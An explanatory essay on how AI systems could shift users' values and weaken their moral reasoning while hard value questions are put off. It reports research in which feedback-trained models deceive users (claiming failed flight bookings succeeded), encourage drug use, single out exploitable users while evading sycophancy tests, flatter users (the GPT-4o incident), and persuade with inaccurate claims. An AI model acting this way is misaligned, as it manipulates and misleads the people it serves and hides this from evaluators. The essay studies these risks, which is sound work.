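# Erosion of human deliberative capacity while value questions are deferred

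## What is being put off, and what is the worry?

In discussions of advanced AI, deferral means leaving hard questions of value unsettled until after powerful AI systems exist. Its supporters want the first such systems to have modest aims, such as keeping everyone safe, and want humanity to work out later, without hurry, what a good long-term future would contain. One objection is that, until they settled these questions, people would be taking advice from AI systems, arguing with them, and reading and watching what they produce. This might change people's values or reduce their ability to think about values at all. Their eventual choice would then depend a good deal on which AI systems happened to exist in the meantime.

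### Minimal targets

The deferred questions include how much the interests of animals or digital minds count, whether a larger population makes the world better, and what, if anything, people should do with other galaxies. None of these questions has a widely accepted answer. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the main advocates of deferral, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

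A powerful AI system still needs a goal while questions about ultimate values are deferred. A minimal target is a goal modest enough to leave those questions open. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* describes one candidate for AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The system's only goal would be to follow the instructions of the people in charge, as they meant them, and to check with them before doing anything consequential. The essay compares the system to a good employee who, even when certain that the boss needs a vacation, asks before rearranging the boss's month. Such an employee has to understand instructions well but doesn't need a theory of the good life. The essay predicts that developers will probably try this approach first, whether or not that is wise.

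Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, recommends a narrower goal for the first system, which would carry out a limited task and get humanity out of immediate danger. MacAskill's current version is more political. He wants a "viatopia", a society in a good position to steer itself. In Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares it to the United States Constitutional Convention, which settled how decisions would be made and left room for experiment.

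The main reason to defer value questions is that people have often been wrong about morality. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. Arbital's entry imagines the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. If people today are wrong about something comparable, writing their values into a system that nobody can later change would make the mistake permanent. Lock-in is the term for values or institutions becoming very hard to change. Deferral also makes agreement easier, since people with very different ideals can all prefer safety and open options to a rival's utopia.

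### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord sets aside a separate period for the postponed work in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its long-term potential is low and stays low. The long reflection follows, in which people take their time deciding which future they want before they do anything irreversible. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the relevant passages, along with some interviews. Ord guessed that the period would last "centuries (or more)". He compared it to the Renaissance, an effort that spanned several centuries and many fields while ordinary life and most kinds of progress went on. People would not have to finish the reflection, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim before each step that could fix a large part of the future.

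MacAskill's account in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is close to this: a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life for "many centuries" before they lock in values or spread to the stars. In earlier interviews he spoke of much longer periods, once of ten billion people working on the problem for 10,000 years and another time of a million years. He reasoned that a civilisation that might last billions of years can spare ten thousand, much as a person can spare a little time to think before choosing a career. These figures are best read as estimates of how much time the question would be worth, not as forecasts. More recently, the essay *For A Deep Reflection* has argued that AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand.

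The economist Robin Hanson is skeptical of the long reflection. In Hanson (2022), *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that any authority strong enough to hold back competition while everyone reflects could itself freeze values in place. MacAskill concedes part of this in what he calls the "lock-in paradox", the idea that some institutions have to be locked in to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson also thinks that expert deliberation has done little to change values in the past. MacAskill partly agrees. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the best moral arguments do influence what people believe, but only as "a weak force", and he presents the long reflection as a way to give that force time to work.

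Advocates always meant AI to take part in the reflection. In one of the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill suggests that AI systems should do moral philosophy, put arguments to people and perhaps create new moral experiences for them. People would still judge what is right and wrong, at least at first, but much of what they heard would come from AI. He calls the alternative, telling an AI to find out what is right and then do it, "quite a reckless thing to do".

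### Idealised values

Reflection is supposed to bring people closer to their idealised values, which are what they would value after some improved process of learning and thinking. Arbital's entry gives the example of someone who asks a friend to bring the orange juice from the refrigerator, when the friend can see that the juice is poisonous. Bringing it would not help, because the person would want something else if they knew what the friend knows. The entry extends this idea from facts to arguments. A man who wants revenge on another family might no longer want it after a long talk about what revenge does to societies.

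*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies this idea to everybody at once. It proposed that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". These projected wishes are the "extrapolated" part, and "coherent" means that the AI acts only where they largely agree. For example, the AI would stop a runaway machine from killing people, because nearly everyone would want that on reflection, but it would not intervene over pizza toppings, because people would go on disagreeing about them. Yudkowsky set a higher bar for steering humanity toward a particular future than for blocking a disaster. He also allowed that the results of the projection might vary widely, and wanted the system to stop and leave the matter pending if they varied too much.

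Coherent extrapolated volition may not avoid the worry, even though the AI would look past what people happen to want at the time. Arbital's entry advises against it as a target for the first powerful system, saying it is far too hard to get right, and suggests it for a second. It would therefore come after at least part of the interim, and it would extrapolate from the minds of the people alive when the system runs, whom the interim would already have shaped. The entry describes a version of this difficulty when it says that one cannot simply ask an AI to predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years and act on that, because the AI would influence what civilisation comes to think.

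### The argument

The worry can be put in four steps.

1. Deferral relies on later people to reflect well on their values.
2. The interim may be long, or dense with AI influence, or both.
3. That influence changes people's values, their capacity to reflect, or both.
4. So the outcome of their reflection may be an artifact of the AI systems of the interim.

The evidence for premise 1 comes mostly from the plans themselves. Ord sets a very high standard for the long reflection. Asked whether it might turn into ordinary politics, he answered that present political discourse is "very poor" and that the reflection should reach conclusions people would still accept in a thousand years. Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA excerpts, had already complained that arguments for leaving moral questions to our descendants assume careful and well-meaning people will be in charge, when most of the danger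 lies in futures where they are not. The premise would be weaker if AI systems did the reflecting and people accepted the results, though someone would still have to decide to trust them.

Supporting premise 2 requires forecasts and data on how people already use AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, while human thought and institutions keep roughly their old pace. They compare this to living through the changes of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would then rely heavily on AI advisers, and MacAskill expects them to hand over more and more decisions as their trust grows. A short interim is therefore not obviously safer. If reflection took centuries, whole generations would grow up among AI systems, but compressing it into a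 few years would avoid this only by having machines do most of the thinking.

Many people already use AI. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of remarks by OpenAI's Adam Fry, reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026 and that its volume of search-like questions was about a fifth of Google's. The user count probably overstates the number of people because, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out, someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Even a much lower figure would be a large share of humanity for one company's product. These figures measure use and don't show how much ChatGPT influences its users, many of whom want help with code or a recipe.

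Premise 3 is the only one that experiments can test, and it contains two different claims. Deliberative capacity is the ability to weigh reasons, notice errors, hear other views and revise one's values. A person's values can change while this capacity stays as good as ever. For example, a man might use an AI assistant to plan his weeks, and it might always present family obligations as burdens to minimize. After two years he cares less about living near his parents, but he still argues well, and if a friend pointed out what had happened, he could think it over and perhaps change back.

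The reverse case is a town councillor who has cared about fairness all her life. For ten years she has asked an assistant what fairness requires in each dispute and has voted accordingly. Then the council must decide whether a digital mind may hold property, a question unlike the earlier ones, and the assistant is unavailable. She still cares about fairness in the same way, but she finds that she cannot work out what her own principle implies.

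A survey of opinions before and after would detect the man's changed values, and a reasoning test taken without the assistant would detect the councillor's weakened capacity, but neither would detect both. Advocates of deferral hope for some change in values, since a long reflection that changed no one's opinions would have been a waste of time. The man's change therefore counts as damage only if one objects to how it came about. Weakened capacity is easier to recognise as damage, because deferral depends on people being able to find and correct their mistakes, including any introduced in the interim.

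Getting from premise 3 to the conclusion takes philosophy as well as data. Suppose the same population could live through the interim twice, each time with assistants trained differently by a different company, and settled on two different ideals. At least one of those ideals would owe something to a particular firm's training choices, which is roughly what "artifact" means here. Yet people who grow up with different parents or in different centuries also end up with different ideals, and few conclude that nobody's values are their own. The objector has to explain what makes the AI case worse and show that the effect would last, since later reflection might undo it.

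Deferral also has to be compared with settling the hard questions now, which would leave them to people whose values also have accidental origins and who would have no second chance. Deferral could still be better than that, even if people's judgment is distorted in the interim. MacAskill himself counts AI's effect on people's capacity to reason and reflect among the things that matter most in how developers design these systems. This suggests that one can accept much of the argument and still favor deferral, while taking the argument as a reason to protect people's judgment in the interim.

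## How could an obedient AI change what its users value?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that an AI system might change its users' values even if it only follows instructions and checks with them before doing anything important. His post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, describes two sources of value corruption, which is a change in someone's values through a process they would reject if they saw it clearly. The change can come from a person's own AI doing its best to help, or from someone else's AI trying to influence them.

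### Judgment outside its familiar range

Dai starts from two well-known weaknesses of machine learning. The first is that a system often does badly under distributional shift, when the situations it meets in use differ from the ones it learned from. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a program that learned to predict car crashes from summer data and then has to make predictions for snowy roads. The second is that a system can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has found or built because the system gets them wrong. For example, changing the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to see can make an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich.

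Dai sees no reason why human value judgments should be free of these weaknesses, since people form their moral reactions in a fairly narrow range of circumstances. In a related discussion, he imagines a player whose computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. He asks whether the player may switch it off, and whether it matters if the player saves the game first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures are running on another machine. Leaving the game on could also be wrong, because the computer might do far more good running something else. Dai had once thought of moral errors as something like software bugs that appear only in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning led him to the gloomier view that people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly in much of what surrounds it.

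An obedient AI could change what its users value in several ways. It might give them so much power, or change their circumstances so quickly, that their moral development can't keep up. Someone who can suddenly copy minds or redesign her own emotions would have to make moral judgments about situations nobody has experienced. The AI might also, on request, build entertainment that some part of a person cannot resist. Video games and social media already have a weaker form of this effect on some people.

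Moral argument is the route most directly relevant to deferral. Suppose a user asks for help thinking about ethics, and the system tries many arguments and keeps the ones the user finds convincing. This process will select good arguments, but also bad ones that exploit some quirk in the user's judgment, even if nobody intends any harm.

Dai concedes that new technology would cause some of this trouble even without AI. But he worries that AI will speed up the invention of new powers and temptations much more than it speeds up the understanding of how to handle them.

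Checking with the user is only a partial safeguard. An assistant that doesn't know which of two strange futures its user would prefer has to explain the choice, and the explanation may determine the answer. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a "thinking partner" afterwards reported priorities that had shifted toward personal concerns, although the conversations never explicitly mentioned values. The effect had receded by the next task, so this is not evidence of lasting corruption. But it was strongest right after the conversation, which is when a system that learns its user's values by talking to them would measure those values.

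### Someone else's AI

Dai's other problem assumes a world with many AI systems, some working for people who would gain if others changed their minds. These people have an incentive to manipulate others. Manipulation here means changing minds other than by giving good reasons, though its exact definition is disputed.

Dai thinks attackers have the easier job. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the desired value or started acting on it, and can train a system to get better at producing that result. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, which also changes minds, and no one has a comparable test for the difference. A person could block all outside contact, including friends who might be passing on what an AI told them, but that would also end moral learning.

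This would hurt some people more than others. Someone who is sure they care only about the glory of their god can tell an AI to filter out every message that might change their mind. Dai can't do that, because he thinks he still has things to learn. So the contest favors people with simple, fixed values over the uncertain and open-minded people on whom deferral depends.

The asymmetry is probably weaker for deep values than for purchases or votes, because an attacker who wants a lasting conversion may have to wait months to see whether it lasted, and gets far less data from each attempt. Defense might also be easier than Dai supposes. In a later exchange with him, another researcher suggested that a person's AI could warn that a letter was one-sided and offer the best counterarguments. Dai replied that bad counterarguments can be persuasive too, so this would expose the user to a second persuader.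 That seems right if the AI picks counterarguments for their persuasiveness. An AI that only pointed out missing facts would be less dangerous, but it would also protect less well against a subtle argument about ethics.

### Would people notice?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that people can reason explicitly and can often tell when a situation is beyond their understanding. Explicit reasoning has served humans well in environments very unlike the ones in which they evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said both may favor a conclusion people want to believe. He cited Nazism and cults as cases where human persuaders had already overcome both. Shah mentioned a finding consistent with this worry, that the same adversarial example tends to fool neural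 networks of different designs, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help.

Shah's point does count against the idea that human judgment fails as soon as people face unfamiliar questions. People have worked out tolerable rules for organ donation and in vitro fertilisation, which none of their ancestors had to consider. But that took decades and a great deal of public argument, and a fast interim might not allow that much time.

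The programmer Vladimir Slepnev took nearly the opposite view. He considers reflection the dangerous part and gut feeling the safety check, because a grand theory may recommend killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, which people rightly reject by instinct. Dai answers with his example of the evolved game creatures. People have strong instincts about mass murder but very little instinct about whether deleting one of two identical minds is wrong, and many of the deferred questions look more like the game than like mass murder. Irresistible entertainment would also work on instinct itself, so instinct is a poor guard against that route.

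Other commenters doubted that the problem makes sense, asking how someone's values can be wrong if those values are the standard. Dai had no complete answer, but he thought some values were plainly more arbitrary than others. A value that someone holds because a cosmic ray struck their brain has less authority than one with deep reasons behind it. Another commenter argued that if people can never identify when their values misfire, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, they are immune. This argument leaves out the most common case, in which people discover the mistake afterwards or someone else discovers it for them. Former cult members, for example, often recognise what happened to them. Recognising a mistake late is good enough when the damage is reversible, which is why supporters of deferral put so much weight on avoiding irreversible steps.

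Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted most of the argument. He agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. He disagreed, mildly by his own account, about how important the problem is and how much extra work on it would achieve, compared with intent alignment, the task of getting AI to try to do what its user wants. The researcher in the later exchange disagreed more strongly. He guessed that failed alignment was about 100 times more likely than AI persuasion to be an existential problem, and put the chance for persuasion at around one in a thousand. Dai put the ratio between one and five. The researcher called the figures "very fake", and they are best read as showing how far apart two informed people were.

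Christiano's reply is about where the next researcher should spend time, and he may well be right about that. It is less comforting for someone who favors deferral, because deferral assumes intent alignment is solved and is more vulnerable than most plans to damage to human judgment. Christiano also expects AI systems to do most of the work on good deliberation eventually, but he warned that a lot of damage could happen before then.

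### Training that rewards changed preferences

Dai's first problem does not explain why a system would tend to change its users in one direction rather than another. Research on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see in a feed, offers an explanation. Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender whose designers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, and both count equally. They call a change that a system causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a change can be welcome. For example, a collision alarm that works leaves fewer collisions to predict.

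Making a system myopic, by rewarding it only for the present step, is meant to leave it nothing to gain from changing future users, but Krueger and colleagues found that this precaution can fail. In their small game, an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and adds a full point in the next round, so an agent trained only on the present round should never cooperate, and under ordinary training agents almost never did. The researchers then added an outer layer of training that ran many agents side by side and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's own training still ignored the future. Agents that had been cooperating were collecting the points from their earlier moves when the selection took place, so they were copied more often.

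In this game, cooperation stands for any investment in a more rewarding future, including making users more predictable. Rotating the agents among copies of the game, so that each agent's investment went to another, mostly fixed the problem. The same fix worked poorly in a simulated news recommender, where the outer layer produced faster and larger drift in readers' interests. The simulation was built on the assumption that showing an article increases interest in its topic, so the experiment shows how a training method can amplify drift, but not how much real readers drift.

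*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this could harm users. It compared a recommender trained for long-run engagement with one trained for immediate engagement, using simulated users. The long-run recommender scored higher on engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, but lower when the same choices were judged by users' initial preferences, −0.08 against 1.99. A third version, penalized for moving users away from their initial preferences and from those they would have developed with random recommendations, scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by initial preferences. The researchers designed the simulation to favor manipulation by making users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them.

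### A worked example

Suppose Nadia writes a page each week about what she owes to distant strangers and asks an assistant to assess her reasoning. She rates each reply from 0 to 10, and training favors whatever earns the highest total. Candid replies point out real faults in her argument, though not always the most important ones, and she always gives them a 6. Flattering replies praise whatever she wrote. She finds them nearly useless at first and gives the first one a 3, but she gets used to praise, and each flattering reply raises her rating of the next one by 2 points until it reaches 9.

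| Round | Candid: rating | Candid: total | Flattering: rating | Flattering: total | Flattering: total by Nadia's original standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 9 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 9 | 33 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 9 | 42 | 18 |

After *H* rounds, for *H* of 3 or more, flattery has earned 9*H* − 12 points and candor has earned 6*H*, so flattery is ahead whenever *H* is greater than 4. Over six rounds it wins by 42 to 36, even though by Nadia's original standard it is worth only half as much as candor. The system doesn't need a goal of changing her to favor flattery, which earns more in total because she has become easier to please.

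*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under general conditions, an AI scores highest on user approval by changing the user's preferences. In the proof, a person has two possible sets of preferences, and the AI can cause a one-way change from the first to the second. If the average approval available after the change is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best available before it, then over a long enough period the highest-scoring behavior includes causing the change. In the paper's example, turning a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist loses 100 points once and earns 100 points in every later round, so the AI has a net gain from the third round.

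Training on single replies would protect Nadia, since 6 is more than 3, but it would not protect everyone. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so only a system trained over a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons, but they conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) raises a similar concern about chatbots. Developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking chatbots are most appealing.

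### From feeds to chatbots

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this kind of training on language models. They took a safety-trained model, let it talk to simulated users who gave thumbs up or down, retrained it on the ratings and repeated the process. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use when users wanted encouragement, agreeing with extreme political opinions and claiming to have booked flights when the booking had failed. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, often showed no change.

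The obvious fixes had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model began talking users out of the trip instead, asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. These experiments mostly show a model exploiting weaknesses users already had rather than giving them new preferences. One would expect training over longer conversations to change preferences more, but it was unstable and added little harm. The users were also simulated, since deliberately training a model to do this to real people would be hard to justify.

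A milder case affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users in trial comparisons liked it and the company went ahead. Complaints then led to a quick reversal, which is somewhat reassuring about changes that people can notice within days, but a drift over several years would be much harder to notice.

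Sycophancy persists, and it is more common in conversations that touch on values. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a 2026 Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier detected sycophantic behavior in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

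Researchers have made it easier to train models on their interactions with users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) turns users' complaints and corrections into training data and adds a summary of each user's long-term preferences. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a small model started out even with the model it was compared against, then won more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions with a simulated preference. Both methods aim to give people what they ask for, mostly in matters like tone and format. The same methods would also supply the feedback loop in Nadia's example.

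### Which version of the user should count?

Scoring every reply by Nadia's original standard would fix the example, since flattery would then lose in every round. But if she changed her mind for good reasons, the system would still apply her old standard. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a client approves of at the start and then keeps encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. In the simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), tying an AI more tightly to people's past preferences consistently left the population worse off, though faster updating could offset some of the loss.

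Current assistants already tend to rely on outdated ideas of what users want. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation in which events in users' lives had changed their preferences. All of the models picked the outdated preference more often than random error would explain. This makes it less likely that today's assistants steer people's values skilfully and deliberately, but a system can be rewarded for changing people even if it doesn't track how they change.

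Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count. If a system is scored only by the user's final preferences, it is free to change them, because the user's earlier objections don't count. Scoring by one privileged set of preferences, the category in which they place Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, requires someone to choose the set, and satisfying it can still move the user's actual preferences away from it. They also propose allowing only policies that every possible version of the user would prefer to having no AI, but in several of their examples, the only policy that passes this test is doing nothing.

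We cannot tell from the mathematics which changes are corrupting. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the conspiracy theories in the story about Bob were replaced with something beneficial, we could find the influence desirable even though all the numbers stayed the same. Nadia's table would also look the same if she had begun by disliking hard criticism and slowly learned to value it. Dai's difficulty about defense arises here too, because a training signal made of approval doesn't distinguish education from manipulation.

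*Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes to limit the amount of influence, whatever its direction. It would cap how far a system may move a person's preferences, both in total and in any one step, measured against a baseline of how those preferences would otherwise have developed. Carroll and colleagues could compute such a baseline in 2022 because their users were simulations they had written. For people who have taken advice from AI since childhood, no one will be able to observe how their values would have developed without it.

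## Can a conversation with an AI change someone's moral views?

Most of the training experiments in the previous section used simulated users, but experiments with real people show that a few minutes with a chatbot can change how someone judges a moral case or a policy. The change usually shrinks over the following weeks and months. Few of the experiments measured anything as deep as a person's values.

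### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this question, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight descriptions of fairly minor wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a man loudly telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful. Participants rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

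For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to shift the participant's rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the participant had first rated the act above 5, for example by bringing up the pressure on the wrongdoer, and for strictness if the rating was below 5, for example by pointing to foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

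| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages cover the 26 people who experienced all three conditions. The other 21 gave no rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Across all 47, arguments for leniency lowered the average rating from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later it was 6.81.

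Teng and colleagues report that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The later ratings had moved slightly further than the immediate ones, but the difference was not significant in either direction, so it could easily be noise. The sample was also small, and the researchers had planned it to detect only large effects.

They also conclude that participants did not notice the persuasion, on the grounds that participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it and find it convincing.

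### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

A more serious problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose someone would normally give the manager a 7 but enters a 9 because she is in a bad mood. Her next rating will probably be lower, whether or not she has talked to anyone. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same directions they would tend to move without it.

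The steady average for neutral chats doesn't rule this out, because downward drift in high ratings would cancel upward drift in low ones. The overall index of persuasion has the same flaw. Movement toward the middle counts as a success for the persuasive chatbot, but rises and falls offset each other for the neutral one.

Teng and colleagues say they excluded regression to the mean. In their supplement, they split the acts from the neutral chats by whether their ratings had started above or below 5, which gives a fair comparison for each direction of persuasion. Right after the conversation, the persuaded ratings had moved significantly more than the matching neutral ones, though only narrowly for leniency. So the immediate effect is probably real.

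The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. By the two-week follow-up, the high ratings from the neutral chats had also fallen significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues read this as a sign that persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two groups had shrunk. They don't report a test comparing the total change from the first rating to the last in both groups, which would be more useful. Some of the effect may have lasted, but these results don't show how much.

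The neutral chats also gave people no reason to think further about the act. Thinking for five minutes about why a manager might promote a relative could soften a harsh judgment without any persuasion. A chatbot that discussed the same act evenhandedly would have been a better comparison.

### Reasons or deference?

Whether such a change is worrying depends partly on how it happens. Someone who changes her mind because a chatbot raised a good point has learned something. But she might instead adopt a view simply because the chatbot recommended it, which philosophers call deference. This is unrelated to the deferral discussed so far. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to find out which is more common. Their three UK experiments used everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200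 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Half of the advice favored the selfish option and half the generous one, and participants' answers followed the advice they had read. Attributing the advice to a human philosopher instead of the model made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

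In the second experiment, 490 people first tried an AI adviser that gave either sensible help or nonsense. The nonsense version told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. Participants thought poorly of it, but when it then gave normal advice about a dilemma, they changed their answers about as much as people who had used the sensible version.

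In the third experiment, all 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option, but the reasons given for it varied. Some participants got good reasons, some got only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and the rest got absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. A recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.9 points toward the selfish option on a 100-point scale, while one with absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons.

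Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept moral advice when it "seems good enough", checking for obvious nonsense but otherwise going along with it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. Judging by the published averages, good reasons moved people by about 10 points, an effect that may be real but too small for the study to confirm. The version without reasons also reminded people that they could get $300 instead of $200, so some of them may have been weighing the main argument for breaking the promise. Landes and colleagues also cite a separate experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl that supports their conclusion. It used a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, and it also found that adding a justification made ChatGPT's advice no more persuasive.

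If people check an AI's reasons only for obvious nonsense, the check will rarely help them, because current AI systems seldom give absurd reasons. A subtle mistake about what we owe to digital minds would sound as sensible as good advice. Someone who adopts a correct answer this way still hasn't learned why it is correct, so she is poorly prepared to judge the next question alone.

### Larger experiments on politics

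Experiments on political persuasion have involved far more people. The largest set, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK and covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6 points for reading a 200-word message it had written.

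Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then looked at what makes a model more persuasive. Bigger models did better, but training after the initial stage mattered more. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training adds 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A small open model became about as persuasive as the older of those two versions when a second program picked its most persuasive replies. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

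Of the eight strategies tested, telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, or fitting an argument to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

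Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations with an AI fact-checker, validated against professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% accurate. But when they told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods look like a side effect, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A developer who trained a model to persuade could therefore unintentionally make it less accurate.

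Telling a model to use many facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave this instruction to several newer models and found that it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. They also found that chatbots were more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. Talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for reduced tuition at state colleges by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for watching a short video of a human advocate.

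AI is also more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI was more persuasive than every group, even after the debaters had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from writing more, since it wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly a debater's length and speed, the two were equally persuasive.

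People in the same experiments were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. So the success of fact-heavy arguments doesn't show that people weighed evidence well. Each claim may have strengthened the case, or people may have taken a long list of claims as a sign that the case was strong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations.

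### Writing assistants and warnings

AI can also influence opinions without arguing. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favored one side. They were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

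Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested the same idea with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions again moved toward those in the assistant's suggestions. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions influenced people more than ready-made arguments for the same position did, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

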